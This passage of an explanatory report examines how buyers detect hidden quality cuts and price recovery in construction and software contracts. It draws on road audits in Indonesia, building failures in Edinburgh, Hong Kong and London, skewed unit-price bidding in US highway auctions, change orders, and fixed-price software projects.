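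An elected village team, rather than a contractor, bought the materials and hired the workers, so these were not ordinary fixed-price contracts. Each village received a lump sum, typically about $8,800, and could spend anything left over on other development projects if a village meeting approved. The team members could not lawfully keep the savings. Much of the missing money was therefore probably stolen and covered up with false accounts, whereas a contractor who uses less rock than the buyer expected may be breaking no rule. The case is still relevant to contractors because it shows how much can go missing under a surface that looks finished.

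### What the audits changed

Before construction began, Olken told 283 of the villages, chosen at random by subdistrict, that the government's audit agency would definitely audit their road. The other villages faced the usual audit chance of about 4 percent. The auditors would inspect the accounts and the construction, and then read their findings aloud at a public meeting.

The threat of an audit reduced missing spending but did not eliminate it. In the audited villages, missing spending averaged 0.192, so a village that reported $8,000 had put about $6,600 into its road. Olken puts the average reduction at about eight percentage points, though the estimate is not very precise. When he compared villages only within the same district and looked at the road alone, the reduction fell to 4.8 points, which could have been due to chance. When he included the culverts and retaining walls, it was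 9 points and clearly significant.

The audits seem to have worked mainly as a threat. The reductions were similar whether auditors visited a village both during and after construction or only afterwards, when the engineers had already dug their holes. Greater skill among the builders does not explain the change, because inexpensive aspects of quality, such as how well the road was compacted and the shape of the rocks, stayed the same, and a more skilled team would presumably have improved those too.

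Even when villages were certain to be audited, nearly a fifth of the money was still missing. The auditors reported at least one problem in 90 percent of the villages, but most of their findings concerned procedure, which doesn't prove theft. Half of the villages had not kept the daily ledger properly, and 38 percent had not followed the rules for buying materials.

The auditors also rated the physical condition of each road. Olken's engineers filled out the same checklist independently, and the two sets of ratings tended to agree, so the auditors were not simply making up their answers. Yet roads that the auditors rated higher did not have less money missing. Their ratings of the paperwork were a better guide, since a village that scored one standard deviation better had 5.5 percentage points less spending missing. An experienced inspector can apparently judge a road's visible condition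 quite well and still learn little about how much material is in it.

The village teams also gave more jobs to officials' relatives when their projects were audited. The auditors didn't check who had been hired. Olken suggests that nepotism may have replaced some of the theft, but notes that officials might also have hired relatives because they trusted them to work harder.

Stronger punishment might have helped. Olken estimates that the audits would cut missing spending to about 6 percent in villages where the head faced an election within two years. These heads had more to lose from a public reading of the findings.

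Olken also tried using the villagers as inspectors. In some villages, his team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending, and attendance rose by about 40 percent. The invitations substantially reduced missing wages but had no effect on missing materials. A worker knows whether he has been paid and wants his money, while the harm from a thin road is spread over the whole village. Similarly, a building's users can report a door that sticks but are unlikely to notice a missing steel bar.

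### Better builders at the same price

Poor quality may also come from how buyers choose contractors. *Can Electronic Procurement Improve Infrastructure Provision?* (Lewis-Faupel, Neggers and colleagues, 2016) studied what happened when governments in India and Indonesia moved parts of their bidding process online. Quality improved, but the study found no evidence that prices fell.

The earlier working paper, Lewis-Faupel, Neggers and colleagues (2014), describes a large rural road program in India. Each contract went to the lowest bidder that officials considered technically qualified. Under the old paper system, contractors complained of being physically prevented from submitting bids, and there were claims that officials altered or lost documents. In 95 percent of a sample of 190 contracts from the state of Uttar Pradesh, officials evaluated only one price, because nobody else had bid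 or they had disqualified everyone else.

Nine of the 27 states and territories in the study switched to electronic bidding by 2009. Lewis-Faupel and colleagues compared the change in road quality in those states with the change in states that kept paper bidding. Retired engineers from other states had picked roads at random, inspected them, and graded the materials and workmanship as satisfactory or unsatisfactory.

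Under the paper system, 83 percent of completed roads passed their first inspection. Electronic bidding raised the pass rate by about 12 percentage points, but there was no significant change when the sample included unfinished roads, which are harder to judge. Final payments to contractors fell by an estimated 2.5 percent, which is too little to distinguish from no change.

Between half and four-fifths of the improvement came from better contractors winning, according to the researchers' estimates of the average quality of each contractor's roads. Local firms won 58 percent of contracts under the paper system, and their share fell by 11 percentage points under the online one. The number of bids did not rise significantly, so the online system may have helped mainly by letting good firms from elsewhere compete.

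The buyers kept awarding contracts to the lowest bidder and paid about the same, but they got better roads. The lowest-price rule therefore doesn't determine quality by itself, and part of the problem in India was that some good firms never got to bid. Lewis-Faupel and colleagues still suspect that the rule encourages bidders to protect their profits by cutting quality. They couldn't test this because the rule was the same before and after the change.

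### Loose walls and short piles

Official inquiries into building failures can be much more detailed than statistical studies, but they examine only work that went badly wrong. In January 2016, a storm brought down about nine tonnes of brickwork at Oxgangs Primary School in Edinburgh before any children had arrived. The city later closed 17 schools built under the same scheme while engineers checked their walls.

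The architect John Cole led the inquiry and published his *Report of the Independent Inquiry into the Construction of Edinburgh Schools* in 2017. The wall at Oxgangs had two layers of masonry joined by steel ties across a gap. Many of the ties did not reach far enough into the outer layer to hold it in a strong wind. Engineers found similar faults at the other schools, along with gaps in the barriers meant to slow the spread of fire.

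Several parties could have caught the problem while the walls were still open. The bricklaying subcontractor and the main contractor were both supposed to supervise the work. The private partnership that ran the scheme relied on the contractor, and the council relied on the partnership. Nobody independent of the builder inspected the brickwork closely and regularly on the client's behalf.

The payment arrangements should have discouraged hidden defects. The council paid the partnership a regular charge over decades for schools that were fit to use, and it withheld money when the schools closed. That gave the partnership a strong interest in sound walls, but the bricklayers had finished and been paid years before the closures. A long-term incentive for the company at the top does little good if that company doesn't check its builder's work.

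Cole thought that the way the city had used private finance increased the risk of bad buildings, but he did not conclude that private finance inevitably produces them. He put most of the blame on workmanship and supervision. The defect fits carelessness at least as well as deliberate saving. A tie that stops short of the mortar costs as much as one that reaches it, so the builder could have saved only time.

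In late 1999, engineers found that two unfinished public housing towers in Sha Tin, Hong Kong, were sinking unevenly. The towers stood on deep concrete piles that should have reached solid rock, but many were too short. The Housing Authority eventually demolished both towers.

The Housing Department was supposed to check the depth of each pile before the contractor poured the concrete. Workers deceived its staff with measuring tapes that had a section cut out, so shallow holes appeared deep enough. Courts later convicted people from the piling firms. This was fraud, which goes beyond quality shading, but it shows that a simple check can fail when the inspector relies on the contractor's equipment.

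Piling contractors on Hong Kong public housing commonly worked for a lump sum and carried the risk of bad ground, so they had to pay for the extra digging if the rock was deeper than expected. In 2003, a select committee of Hong Kong's Legislative Council criticised the pressure to build quickly, the practice of choosing low bids, the layers of subcontracting and the department's weak supervision. Price was part of its explanation, but a competent inspector who measured the piles himself would have caught the short ones.

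### When the client asks for the saving

A contractor who uses cheap materials is not always shading quality. The Grenfell Tower fire in London in June 2017 killed 72 people after flames spread up the building through its new cladding. The cladding panels had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely.

The architects had proposed zinc panels. The client, an organisation that managed housing for the local council, was over budget, and before awarding the contract it held private talks with the contractor, Rydon, about reducing the price. Switching to aluminium panels with a plastic core saved the client about £293,000. Rydon also profited from the change, because it kept part of the saving that its cladding subcontractor had offered.

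The client had asked for savings and knew it was getting cheaper cladding, so the change does not count as quality shading, although the client did not understand how dangerous the panels were. In its final report of September 2024, the Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that the panels' manufacturer had deliberately concealed the danger. It also found that the architects, the cladding subcontractor and Rydon had failed to make sure the cladding was safe, and that the council's building inspectors had approved work they should have stopped.

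A homeowner who agrees to thinner mortar to save $400 can decide sensibly only if somebody tells her how it will affect the wall. At Grenfell, the client agreed to a cheaper product without being told how it would affect the building. Better inspection of workmanship would not have solved the problem, because the dangerous panels were the ones everybody had agreed to install.

### Why a sample can miss so much

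Nobody can check every tie in a wall, so inspectors look at a sample and accept the work if the sample is good enough. This is called acceptance sampling. Suppose a tenth of the ties are loose and an inspector checks ten at random. Each check has a 90 percent chance of landing on a sound tie, so the chance that all ten are sound is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

The inspector will therefore pass this wall about one time in three without finding anything wrong. If the rules allow one loose tie in the sample, the wall passes 74 percent of the time. More checks help a great deal when defects are common, but much less when they are rare.

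| Share of items that are defective | 10 checks find none | 30 checks find none | 50 checks find none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 55% | 36% |
| 10% | 35% | 4% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 3% | 0.002% | Almost never |

The figures in the table hold only if the inspector recognises every defect he looks at and picks the items at random. If he notices only half of the defects, the chance of finding nothing in ten checks of the first wall rises from 35 to 60 percent. If he always checks the ties near the scaffold ladder, he may learn only about the bricklayer who worked there, and a contractor who knows the routine can take more care in that spot.

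Olken got useful results from only ten holes because he was measuring an average. The holes exposed just 1.6 square metres of road, but if a team has spread a quarter less rock along the whole length, almost any hole will show it. Ten holes would be a poor way to find a single weak patch, and for the same reason ten checks can be far too few to find a few dangerous ties.

Inspection can work much less well than the arithmetic allows if the buyer does very little of it. Before a utility in Rome reformed its system, its contractors met only about 25 percent of the requirements that inspectors checked.

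### When the contractor does the testing

Highway agencies in the United States often let contractors test their own asphalt, and run fewer tests themselves as a check. Contractors' pay can depend on their results, so they have a reason to prefer good ones.

*Quality Assurance of Hot-Mix Asphalt* (Turochy, Willis and Parker, 2006) compared contractors' test results in Georgia with those of the state's transportation department. The averages seldom differed much. The spread differed more often, and the state's results were usually more variable. Parker and Turochy later found a broadly similar pattern in several other states.

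A smaller spread in test results can be worth money to a contractor even when the average is the same. Suppose the asphalt should contain 5 percent binder, the sticky material that holds the stones together, and the agency accepts anything from 4.6 to 5.4 percent. If the results follow a bell curve around 5 percent, about 82 percent fall within the limits when the standard deviation is 0.3, and about 95 percent when it is 0.2. A contractor could get from the first spread to the second by quietly repeating any test that came out badly.

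A contractor's results could also be more consistent for innocent reasons. The contractor usually tests more often than the agency and may use the same technician and equipment each time. The comparisons show that an agency should not treat the two sets of tests as interchangeable, but they don't show that contractors cheat.

In one Hong Kong case, the courts did establish that tests had been faked. Staff at a laboratory testing concrete for the bridge linking Hong Kong with Zhuhai and Macau were supposed to crush sample cubes within a set time. When they missed the deadline, some changed the clocks on the testing machines. Some also replaced the cubes with stronger ones or with a metal calibration piece. Anti-corruption investigators made arrests in 2017, and several staff were later convicted.

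A private company ran the laboratory for the government. Its staff were hiding that they had not done their own work on time, and they had no need to save anyone money on concrete. Testing is another service whose quality is hard for the buyer to see, and the tester can cut corners just as the builder can.

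## How do contractors recover money through change orders and claims?

A contractor who signs at a low price can try to raise it afterward instead of cutting quality to make a profit. Researchers have recorded British contractors explaining how they do this, and economists have looked for the same conduct in highway departments' records. Contractors clearly set their prices to profit from changes they expect, but buyers may not lose much by it, because changes also cost contractors money and competition pushes bids down.

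### Planning for extra money before bidding

For *Planning for Claims*, Rooke, Seymour and Fellows (2004) studied seven British construction projects worth £1.5 million to £60 million. They sat in on twelve site meetings and recorded 45 hours of interviews, 18 of them with people not directly involved in the seven projects. The interviewers asked few questions and mostly let people talk about how they ran their contracts.

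One of these people, an estimator who worked out bids for a large contractor, explained how he used the bill of quantities, the client's list of the items in a job and the amount of each. The estimator prices every item and looks for mistakes. When he finds one, he said, "you don't point it out to them". He raises his price for an item if he thinks the job will need more of it than the bill lists, and lowers it, sometimes to zero, if he thinks the job will need less. The client pays for the quantities the job actually uses, so the contractor profits from the client's errors.

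An engineer at another large contractor described a way of profiting from delays. If the client has to get a water main moved, the contractor schedules work on that spot to start as soon as the main is due to be moved. The engineer said that water companies never finish on time and that the client has to pay for the delay. Suppose an idle crew costs £4,000 a day and the water company finishes ten days late. The contractor can claim £40,000, although he might have avoided the loss by planning other work for those days.

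The estimator's firm also looked for jobs that were likely to go wrong. One project it targeted had ten civil engineering contracts, with five mechanical and electrical contracts running through all of them, and the estimator called it "a recipe for disaster". Another client gave bidders five days to price the reshaping of a bank, issued two amendments, and then telephoned to change the slope. The firm bid £148,000, and the estimator took the client's confusion as a sign that more changes would follow.

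### Claims that start with a loss

Many of the claims Rooke and colleagues came across began on site, after something went wrong. One £3 million project was on the site of a demolished brewery. The client's ground report showed few obstructions, and the contract made the contractor responsible for ground conditions. The contractor then found a stone slab three and a half metres down, under almost the whole site. Most of the client's test holes had stopped above it, and the deeper ones had missed it by chance.

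Removing the slab and restoring the site cost £20,000. The client's architect cited the contract, and the contractor replied that he had priced the job from the client's own report. Work stopped until a new project manager agreed to split the cost. The manager still believed the contractor was right, but said he had settled because "we were desperate for money".

The same manager was pursuing another claim over a mistake that he admitted was the contractor's. His team had missed a note on a crowded drawing and built the wrong detail. He thought the drawing was confusing enough to excuse the error, but the client refused to pay.

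Nobody had planned for the slab, and a fair-minded person could take either side. But both claims arose when the contractor expected to lose money on the job, and another contractor's engineer said that after a loss "you look at bloody everything" for missed opportunities. A loss does seem to give a contractor a reason to search the contract for ways to claim more money, although in Hart and colleagues' model of cost cutting it gives him no extra reason to skimp.

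Some claims had little to do with the work. One man arrived at his office to find his firm loading all its derelict machinery. The firm was sending the machinery to a project about to face a long delay so that it could charge the client for idle equipment.

Whaley (2020), in *Conflict and Claims Culture in Construction*, describes similar disputes in the Gulf states, where he worked as a claims consultant. He traces routine claims to incomplete designs, ambiguous terms and poor contract administration, and says that exaggerated claims and bad records make disputes harder to settle. Both sides contribute to these problems. Because claims consultants work on disputed projects, his account provides little evidence of how many projects go smoothly.

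Rooke and colleagues could not say how common planned claims were. One estimator described a systematic approach, but nobody else confirmed it. The researchers suspect that many staff did not know about it, since the estimator himself had learned of it only gradually.

They also write that a large contractor with enough skilled claims staff can turn an apparent loss of 25 percent into a profit of 3 or 4 percent, but they give no project accounts to support this. A contractor who bids £8 million for work that will cost him £10 million faces a loss of 25 percent of his price. To make a profit of 3.5 percent, he would have to collect about £10.4 million, nearly 30 percent more than he bid, and more still if the extra work cost him anything. On the California highway contracts that Bajari and colleagues studied, the final payment averaged 4.8 percent above the winning bid, although it was sometimes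 more than 50 percent above. A recovery of 30 percent would therefore be possible there, but unusual.

### How a skewed bid works

The estimator's pricing method is called skewed or unbalanced bidding. Suppose a client estimates that a job needs 1,000 units of each of two items, and every unit costs the contractor $10. The contractor notices that the job will actually need 1,500 units of the first item. The table shows what he earns from four different bids.

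| Price per unit: first item, second item | Total bid | Client finally pays | Contractor's cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10, $10 | $20,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | $0 |
| $15, $5 | $20,000 | $27,500 | $25,000 | $2,500 |
| $20, $0 | $20,000 | $30,000 | $25,000 | $5,000 |
| $15, $3 | $18,000 | $25,500 | $25,000 | $500 |

The first three bids look equally cheap at bid opening because the client compares totals based on its own estimates. With prices of $15 and $5, the contractor earns $5 on each of 1,500 units and loses $5 on each of 1,000, for a profit of $2,500. The last bid undercuts an honest rival by $2,000 and still makes money.

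If several bidders spot the same error, they will undercut one another until this profit disappears. With prices of $15 and $2.50, for example, the winner collects exactly his costs of $25,000, and the client pays no more than it would have paid an honest bidder. The client loses most when one contractor knows something his rivals do not.

Skewing is also risky. If the contractor is wrong and the job needs only 500 units of the first item, he loses $2,500 with the bid of $15 and $5, but would have broken even with the honest bid.

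Skewing can also give the job to a less efficient firm, besides raising the price. *Endogenous Risk in Unbalanced Bidding* (Mandell and Nystrom, 2011) gives an example in which a client expects to need 100 cubic metres of gravel and 150 square metres of paving. An efficient contractor bids 10 per unit for both, or 2,500 in all. A less efficient rival correctly expects the job to need more gravel and less paving, so it bids 12 for gravel and 8.5 for paving and wins with a total of 2,475. The job then takes 110 cubic metres of gravel and 145 square metres of paving, and the client pays 2,552.50, compared with the 2,550 the efficient firm would have charged.

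The harm in this example is tiny. If the winner's cost per unit is the same for both items, he profits only if that cost is less than a tenth of a percent above his rival's price. A much less efficient firm would need a much larger error to exploit.

### What contractors do under a lump sum

Skewing works only under a unit-price contract. Under a lump sum, the client in the table pays $20,000 whatever quantities the job uses, so the contractor gains nothing by changing how he divides that sum between the items. He would lose $5,000 at that price. If he bids the $25,000 he needs, he may lose the job to a rival who has not noticed the error and who then suffers the winner's curse.

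A fixed-price contractor can profit instead from work that the contract leaves out. Suppose the drawings omit a drain that would cost $5,000 to build. If the client had included it, competition between bidders would have kept its price close to $5,000. Once a contractor is on site, hiring someone else for the drain is inconvenient, so the contractor may be able to charge $8,000. A bidder who spots the omission can cut his bid by up to $3,000 and be no worse off. Contractors can also claim for delays the client caused, or for ground conditions that differ from the client's report.

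The two sides may disagree about whether the original price covered the drain. The contractor will say that it didn't, and the client will say that any competent builder would have included it. Software vendors and their customers have similar disputes over change requests.

Florida's records show that prices rise under both fixed-price and unit-price contracts. Luo and Takahashi examined 590 fixed-price and 1,208 unit-price contracts from 2004 to 2014. Changes added an average of $51,000, or about 3 percent, to the fixed-price contracts, whose winning bids averaged $1.6 million. They added an average of $185,000, or about 5 percent, to the unit-price contracts, whose winning bids averaged $3.8 million. The fixed price may not explain the difference, because Florida reserves fixed prices for simpler jobs.

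### Looking for skewed bids in highway records

The most direct evidence of skewing comes from Massachusetts. In *Scaling Auctions as Insurance*, Bolotnyy and Vasserman (2023) use "scaling auction" to mean bidding by unit price. They studied the state's bridge maintenance contracts, 440 of them according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2023). For each item, they compared the bidder's price with the state's estimate of the market rate, and the quantity used with the quantity the state expected.

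Bidders asked for relatively more on items that later overran and less on items that underran. Microeconomic Insights' *The case for scaling auctions when spending on infrastructure* reports that the five lowest bidders all showed this pattern, and the winners showed it most strongly. Contractors could evidently predict many of the state's errors. Winners could instead have caused some of the overruns by using more of whatever they had priced high, but a state manager had to supervise the work on site and approve any changes.

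Luo and Takahashi's evidence from Florida is less direct. Even in a unit-price contract, some items have a fixed price regardless of the amount of work, such as clearing the ground or moving equipment to the site. A bidder who expects overruns has an incentive to charge less for these items and more for items paid by quantity, where an overrun brings extra money. Luo and Takahashi found that, among bids for the same contract, those with a one-standard-deviation larger share from items paid by quantity were 3.4 percent lower in total and 7.3 percent more likely to win.

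An honest firm could produce the same pattern. A firm with a depot near the site can move its equipment cheaply, so it will ask less for that item. This lowers its total and raises the share of every other item. Luo and Takahashi allow for lasting differences between firms, which strengthens the result, but a firm's distance from the site changes from job to job.

They also estimated that Florida would have chosen a different winner for 10.3 percent of the unit-price contracts if it had known the final quantities in advance, assuming that bids and quantities stayed the same.

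*Strategic Bidding and Contract Renegotiation* (Jung, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2016) examined all 312 construction projects that Vermont's transportation agency auctioned between May 2004 and December 2009. Change orders affected 82 percent of them. Winning bids averaged 2.3 percent below the agency's cost estimate, but final payments on the projects with change orders averaged 5.6 percent above it.

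Jung and colleagues could not see the contractors' costs, so they estimated them with a model of the auction. The model uses a firm's bid and its rivals' likely bids to infer the costs that would make that bid the most profitable choice. The markup is the amount by which the bid exceeds those costs. In the table, the comparison projects and items are ones whose quantities did not rise. The table gives two figures where Jung and colleagues used two comparison groups.

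| Median markup | Quantity later rose | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Whole project | 8.8% | 4.6% or 6.1% |
| The item whose quantity rose | 12.3% or 15.9% | 5.0% or 6.5% |
| Other items in the same project | 2.2% | 4.7% |

Firms appear to have skewed their bids, charging more for the item whose quantity was going to rise and a little less for the rest. The data cover 312 projects, but the main comparison uses only 72 bids on projects whose quantities rose and 37 or 69 on projects whose quantities did not. Jung and colleagues also had to assume how each project's cost was divided among its items. Two firms won a third of the projects, so competition was weak, and contractors in Vermont may have kept more of the gain than they could elsewhere.

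Shrestha and Paliwal (2026), in *Evaluation of Unbalanced Bidding on Highway Projects*, looked for front-loading in 52 Texas resurfacing projects and found no clear pattern. Contractors front-load by raising the prices of early items and lowering the prices of later ones to get paid sooner. Winning bidders priced traffic control, which comes first, at a median of 36 percent above the state's estimate. But they priced pavement markings, which come last, at about the estimate, and some of the work in between well below it.

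Shrestha and Paliwal found insufficient evidence of systematic unbalanced bidding. They compared bids only with the state's cost estimates, not with the quantities the jobs finally used, so their result does not contradict the findings from Massachusetts.

### Why contractors rarely bid zero

The most profitable bid in the first table charges $20 for one item and nothing for the other, but contractors almost never go that far. Mandell and Nystrom consider three explanations: clients reject such bids, contractors fear losing future work, and contractors dislike risk.

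Bajari and colleagues favour the first explanation for California, where the state can reject a badly unbalanced bid. The state gave 4 percent of the contracts in their data to bidders other than the lowest, and industry sources told them that unbalanced bids were the most likely reason.

Zero prices are also rare where clients have little power to refuse them, so the risk of rejection can't fully explain why bidders avoid them. A Swedish court ruled against a client that had rejected a road maintenance bid over its very low price for snow ploughing. It said the law let a client refuse a bid because the total was too low, but not because a single unit price was. Swedish procurement law also limits how far a public client can reward a contractor for past work, which weakens the second explanation. In Massachusetts, bidders avoided near-zero prices even though the state had never seriously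 penalised anyone for them.

Massachusetts bidders also put less of their total bid on items whose quantities were hard to predict, even when they expected the same overrun. This suggests that they were limiting their own risk, as cautious investors do. Hernández-Chanto and Rivera Mora (2024), in *Optimal Scaling Auctions*, show that a cautious bidder sets unit prices much as a shopper looks for the cheapest basket that will satisfy her, with the client's estimated quantities in place of the shop's prices. Adding a dollar to an item's unit price adds little to the total bid if the client has listed only a small quantity of it, so the bidder raises the unit prices of those items.

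### Why California and Florida gave different answers

Bajari and colleagues found that skewing made little difference in California. According to Mandell and Nystrom, an earlier version of the study covered 414 paving contracts from 1999 and 2000 and found that a 10 percent overrun on an item was associated with a unit price only about 0.27 percent higher. But Luo and Takahashi consider skewing economically important in Florida.

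Luo and Takahashi attribute the difference mainly to the rules for renegotiating prices. In California, the state can renegotiate a unit price if the quantity differs from the estimate by 25 percent or more. Its engineers work out a fair price from earlier bids and other records, and they may insist on doing so after a smaller overrun if a price looks odd. In the first table, the quantity of the first item rises by 50 percent, so California could renegotiate the $15 price and the contractor might lose his gain. Luo and Takahashi give Florida's threshold as 125 percent, so the same overrun would not trigger renegotiation there.

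The two thresholds may be closer than they look. The standard clause for federally funded highway work in the United States allows a new price when a major item rises above 125 percent of its original quantity, an increase of 25 percent. If Florida's figure is measured the same way, its threshold for increases is the same as California's, and the difference in skewing needs another explanation.

Other explanations are possible. In Florida, items already listed in the contract account for about 80 percent of the changes on an average unit-price contract, and bidders can skew the prices of those items in advance. In California, most adjustments involve unlisted work, which has no bid price, so bidders have less to gain from skewing. California can also reject unbalanced bids, which discourages skewing.

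The studies also differ in that Bajari and colleagues assume all bidders have the same expectations about quantities, while Luo and Takahashi let expectations vary by bidder. When bidders share expectations, none has private knowledge to exploit, so the Bajari model leaves less room for skewing to matter.

### Do the changes make contractors richer?

Clients start most changes themselves, at least in Florida, so contractors there are evidently not inventing most of the extra work. Skewing can still harm clients, because a contractor who skews a bid exploits changes that the client was going to make anyway.

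Clients also create many of the opportunities for change orders and claims. Participants in the British study described public bodies that had to spend their budgets before the financial year ended, which left little time for design. They also described designs that had to satisfy so many interested parties that nobody quite finished them. Consultants working for government felt obliged to take the lowest bid for fear of being suspected of corruption.

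Changes can be expensive for contractors too. A crew may have to stop and move elsewhere, suppliers have to alter their deliveries, and managers spend time arguing about money. Bajari and colleagues use the term "adaptation costs" for everything a change costs beyond the extra labour and materials. They estimated these costs at 7.5 to 14 percent of the winning bid in California.

They inferred these costs from the bids, which were higher than the direct costs and payments could explain. If changes were mostly profit, firms that expected them would have bid less to win the job.

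Jung and colleagues report that Bajari and colleagues estimated contractors' markup at 3.7 percent when they ignored changes altogether. The estimate rose to 8.1 percent when they counted the direct costs and revenues of changes, then fell to 3.8 percent when they added adaptation costs. If that last figure is right, contractors in California earned almost nothing extra from changes, and the state was paying mainly for disruption and argument.

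Some of what Bajari and colleagues count as adaptation cost may be a charge for risk. Their model assumes that contractors are indifferent to risk, so if cautious firms bid high on a poorly designed job, it counts the excess as adaptation cost. Bolotnyy and Vasserman, whose model allows for caution, estimate that removing all uncertainty about quantities would cut the state's spending by 14.5 percent on the median contract if bidders' predictions stayed the same.

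If bidders knew the exact quantities, though, they would also stop making mistakes that save the state money. Allowing for this and for changes in who bids, the state would pay nearly 2 percent more.

The Vermont results only partly support the California ones. Jung and colleagues found no clear sign of adaptation costs for whole projects. But the estimated unit costs of changed items were significantly higher, and contractors told the researchers that suppliers charge more for rushed deliveries and give smaller discounts on small orders. Contractors still seem to have earned higher markups on the changed items.

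The state of Texas sharply reduced its spending on change orders from the mid-2000s. De Silva, Dunne and colleagues (2015) estimate that changes to projects raised bidders' costs by 4 to 6 percent before the new policy and by about 1 percent afterwards. Other changes in the industry may have contributed, but the fall suggests that a client can do a good deal to control these costs.

A fixed price may be a poor remedy even where contractors do skew their bids. Luo and Takahashi simulated switching Florida's unit-price contracts to fixed prices and found that expected payments would rise by 2.8 to 6.9 percent, because contractors would charge for the extra risk. A ceiling on the prices of measured items, which would stop the least efficient bidders from skewing, would save less than 0.2 percent. In the version published in 2025, Luo and Takahashi still advised that the buyer should bear the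 risk when it is large and the contractor when it is small.

The estimate for Massachusetts is much higher. In Bolotnyy and Vasserman's simulations, switching to a lump sum raises the cost of the median contract by 42 percent if the contractor pays for every overrun and can never renegotiate the price. If he can renegotiate, the increase falls to between 8.5 and 14 percent, according to Microeconomic Insights. Bolotnyy and Vasserman also simulated the extreme case in which contractors had deliberately caused every profitable overrun, a practice that a lump sum would discourage. That reduced the extra cost by only about 30 percent.

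These are simulations rather than observations of the same bridges under both types of contract. Luo and Takahashi found no significant difference in final payments between the two types in Florida's actual records after controlling for project size and type, though the fixed-price jobs were probably less risky to begin with.

### Low bids that do not last

A client that always takes the lowest bid may choose a contractor who is counting on a higher price later. Decarolis (2014), in *Awarding Price, Contract Performance, and Bids Screening*, tested this on public works in Italy. Many authorities there had been giving contracts to a bidder close to the average price, and they switched to the lowest price at different times. Decarolis used these differences in timing to separate the effect of the new rule from other changes.

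Taking the lowest bid reduced the winning price, but renegotiation after the award cancelled at least half of the saving. If the new rule cut the price of a €1 million job by €100,000, renegotiation would add back at least €50,000. This is stronger evidence than the contractors' own accounts because it compares authorities that changed the rule with others that had not yet done so. It does not show that the winners planned to renegotiate, since a contractor who had honestly underestimated the cost would also ask for more money.

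Some authorities screened the lowest bid before accepting it, to check whether the contractor could do the job at that price. Screening prevented the worse performance that otherwise followed the switch, but it reduced the initial saving by a third. In the same example, the authority would save about €67,000 with screening and at most €50,000 without it. Screening would also delay the contract award.

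## Are fixed-price software projects of lower quality?

The evidence on fixed-price software outsourcing is mixed. Gopal and Koka (2010), in *The role of contracts on quality and returns to quality*, examined 100 projects by a leading Indian vendor and found higher quality under fixed-price contracts than under time-and-materials contracts. Jørgensen (2016), in *A Survey on the Characteristics of Projects with Success*, asked 63 Norwegian software professionals about the last project they completed and found that fixed-price projects brought their clients fewer benefits, as did projects whose clients chose the provider mainly for its low price.

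These results don't necessarily conflict, because software can work well and still do little for the client who ordered it. Together they only weakly support the idea that a fixed price makes software vendors skimp. There is better evidence that clients who choose very low bids have more failed projects, although much of that risk seems to come from passing over more skilled providers.

### Higher ratings at an Indian vendor

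Gopal and Koka (2009), in *The Asymmetric Benefits of Relational Governance*, studied 105 projects by a Bangalore software firm with about 5,000 employees. The firm is probably the same vendor as in the 2010 study, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence.

For each project, a manager at the vendor rated the software from 1 to 5 on reliability, operating cost, response time, ease of use, and how well users could customise its output. Gopal and Koka averaged the five ratings to measure quality. The table compares the two types of contract. The scores for trained staff, turnover and unstable requirements also run from 1 to 5.

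| Average per project | Fixed-price (61 projects) | Time-and-materials (44 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality rating | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Use of trained staff | 2.62 | 2.14 |
| Staff turnover | 1.86 | 2.01 |
| Unstable requirements | 2.30 | 2.15 |
| Team size | 10.8 | 7.5 |
| Duration in days | 353 | 343 |
| Earlier projects for the same client | 10.5 | 4.4 |

The fixed-price projects scored 0.31 points higher for quality. After Gopal and Koka controlled for the other rows of the table, total effort, the client's technical experience and several other features, the difference was 0.27 points (95 percent confidence interval about 0.08 to 0.46). This is a moderate difference, about half a standard deviation.

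They also tried to correct for how the vendor and its clients chose the contracts. They first estimated how likely each project was to get a fixed price, then adjusted for hidden factors that may have affected both the choice and the quality. The difference was again 0.31 points. This is reassuring, but the reliability of the correction depends on how accurately they modeled the choice of contract.

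The vendor's own managers gave the ratings, which is the obvious weakness. Gopal and Koka defend this by arguing that clients find software hard to judge even after delivery. An insider may know about faults that the client hasn't found, which is useful in a study of hidden quality. But these managers were financially responsible for the projects they rated, so they may have rated them generously. That would bias the comparison only if they were more generous to fixed-price projects than to the others.

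Gopal and Koka could check the ratings against defect records for 46 of the projects. Projects with more defects in acceptance testing, or more requests for modifications afterwards, got lower ratings, so the ratings at least partly reflect quality. But among projects with the same number of defects and requests, and similar length and effort, managers still rated the fixed-price ones 0.38 points higher, so recorded defects can't explain the difference. The fixed-price software may have been faster or easier to use, or the managers may have judged it more kindly.

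The ratings also leave out security and how easily another programmer could change the code later. A vendor in a hurry could neglect both without failing an ordinary acceptance test, so one would most expect shading there.

### Who pays for repairs

Gopal and Koka's (2010) explanation was that the vendor bears the greater risk under a fixed price, so it assigns its better trained people to those projects and works more efficiently. They also found that higher quality was associated with higher profit margins only under fixed prices.

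This makes sense for faults that the vendor must repair at its own expense. Suppose a programming mistake costs $200 to prevent and $1,000 to repair during acceptance testing. A fixed-price vendor saves $800 by preventing it. A time-and-materials vendor can bill the client for the repair, so it has less reason to be careful the first time.

The incentives reverse if the fault will appear only after the vendor's responsibility ends. The fixed-price vendor then saves $200 by ignoring it, while the time-and-materials vendor can bill for preventing it. A fixed price could therefore improve the kinds of quality that testing reveals and harm the rest. Hart and colleagues' model of cost cutting covers only the kinds that testing misses, because it assumes that the buyer bears all of the damage.

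The staffing explanation has some support. *Determinants of vendor profitability in two contractual regimes* (Hoermann, Hlavka et al., 2015) cites earlier research finding that vendors put more highly trained staff on fixed-price projects and monitor those projects more closely. In Gopal and Koka's Bangalore data, the use of trained staff was higher under fixed prices and correlated with quality more strongly than anything else they measured. But the quality gap hardly shrank when they controlled for staffing and their other variables. Either their staffing measure was too rough to capture how good the staff were, or something else was raising the ratings.

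If staffing explains the difference, fixed-price clients may benefit at the expense of the vendor's other clients. A vendor with 20 strong developers and 20 weaker ones, for example, might put the strong ones on its fixed-price projects. If every client switched to a fixed price, the vendor would still have the same 40 developers, and average quality would not rise unless it trained them or hired better ones. A comparison within one vendor may therefore exaggerate what clients as a group would gain from fixed prices, because it partly measures how the vendor divides its staff.

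### What the client got out of it

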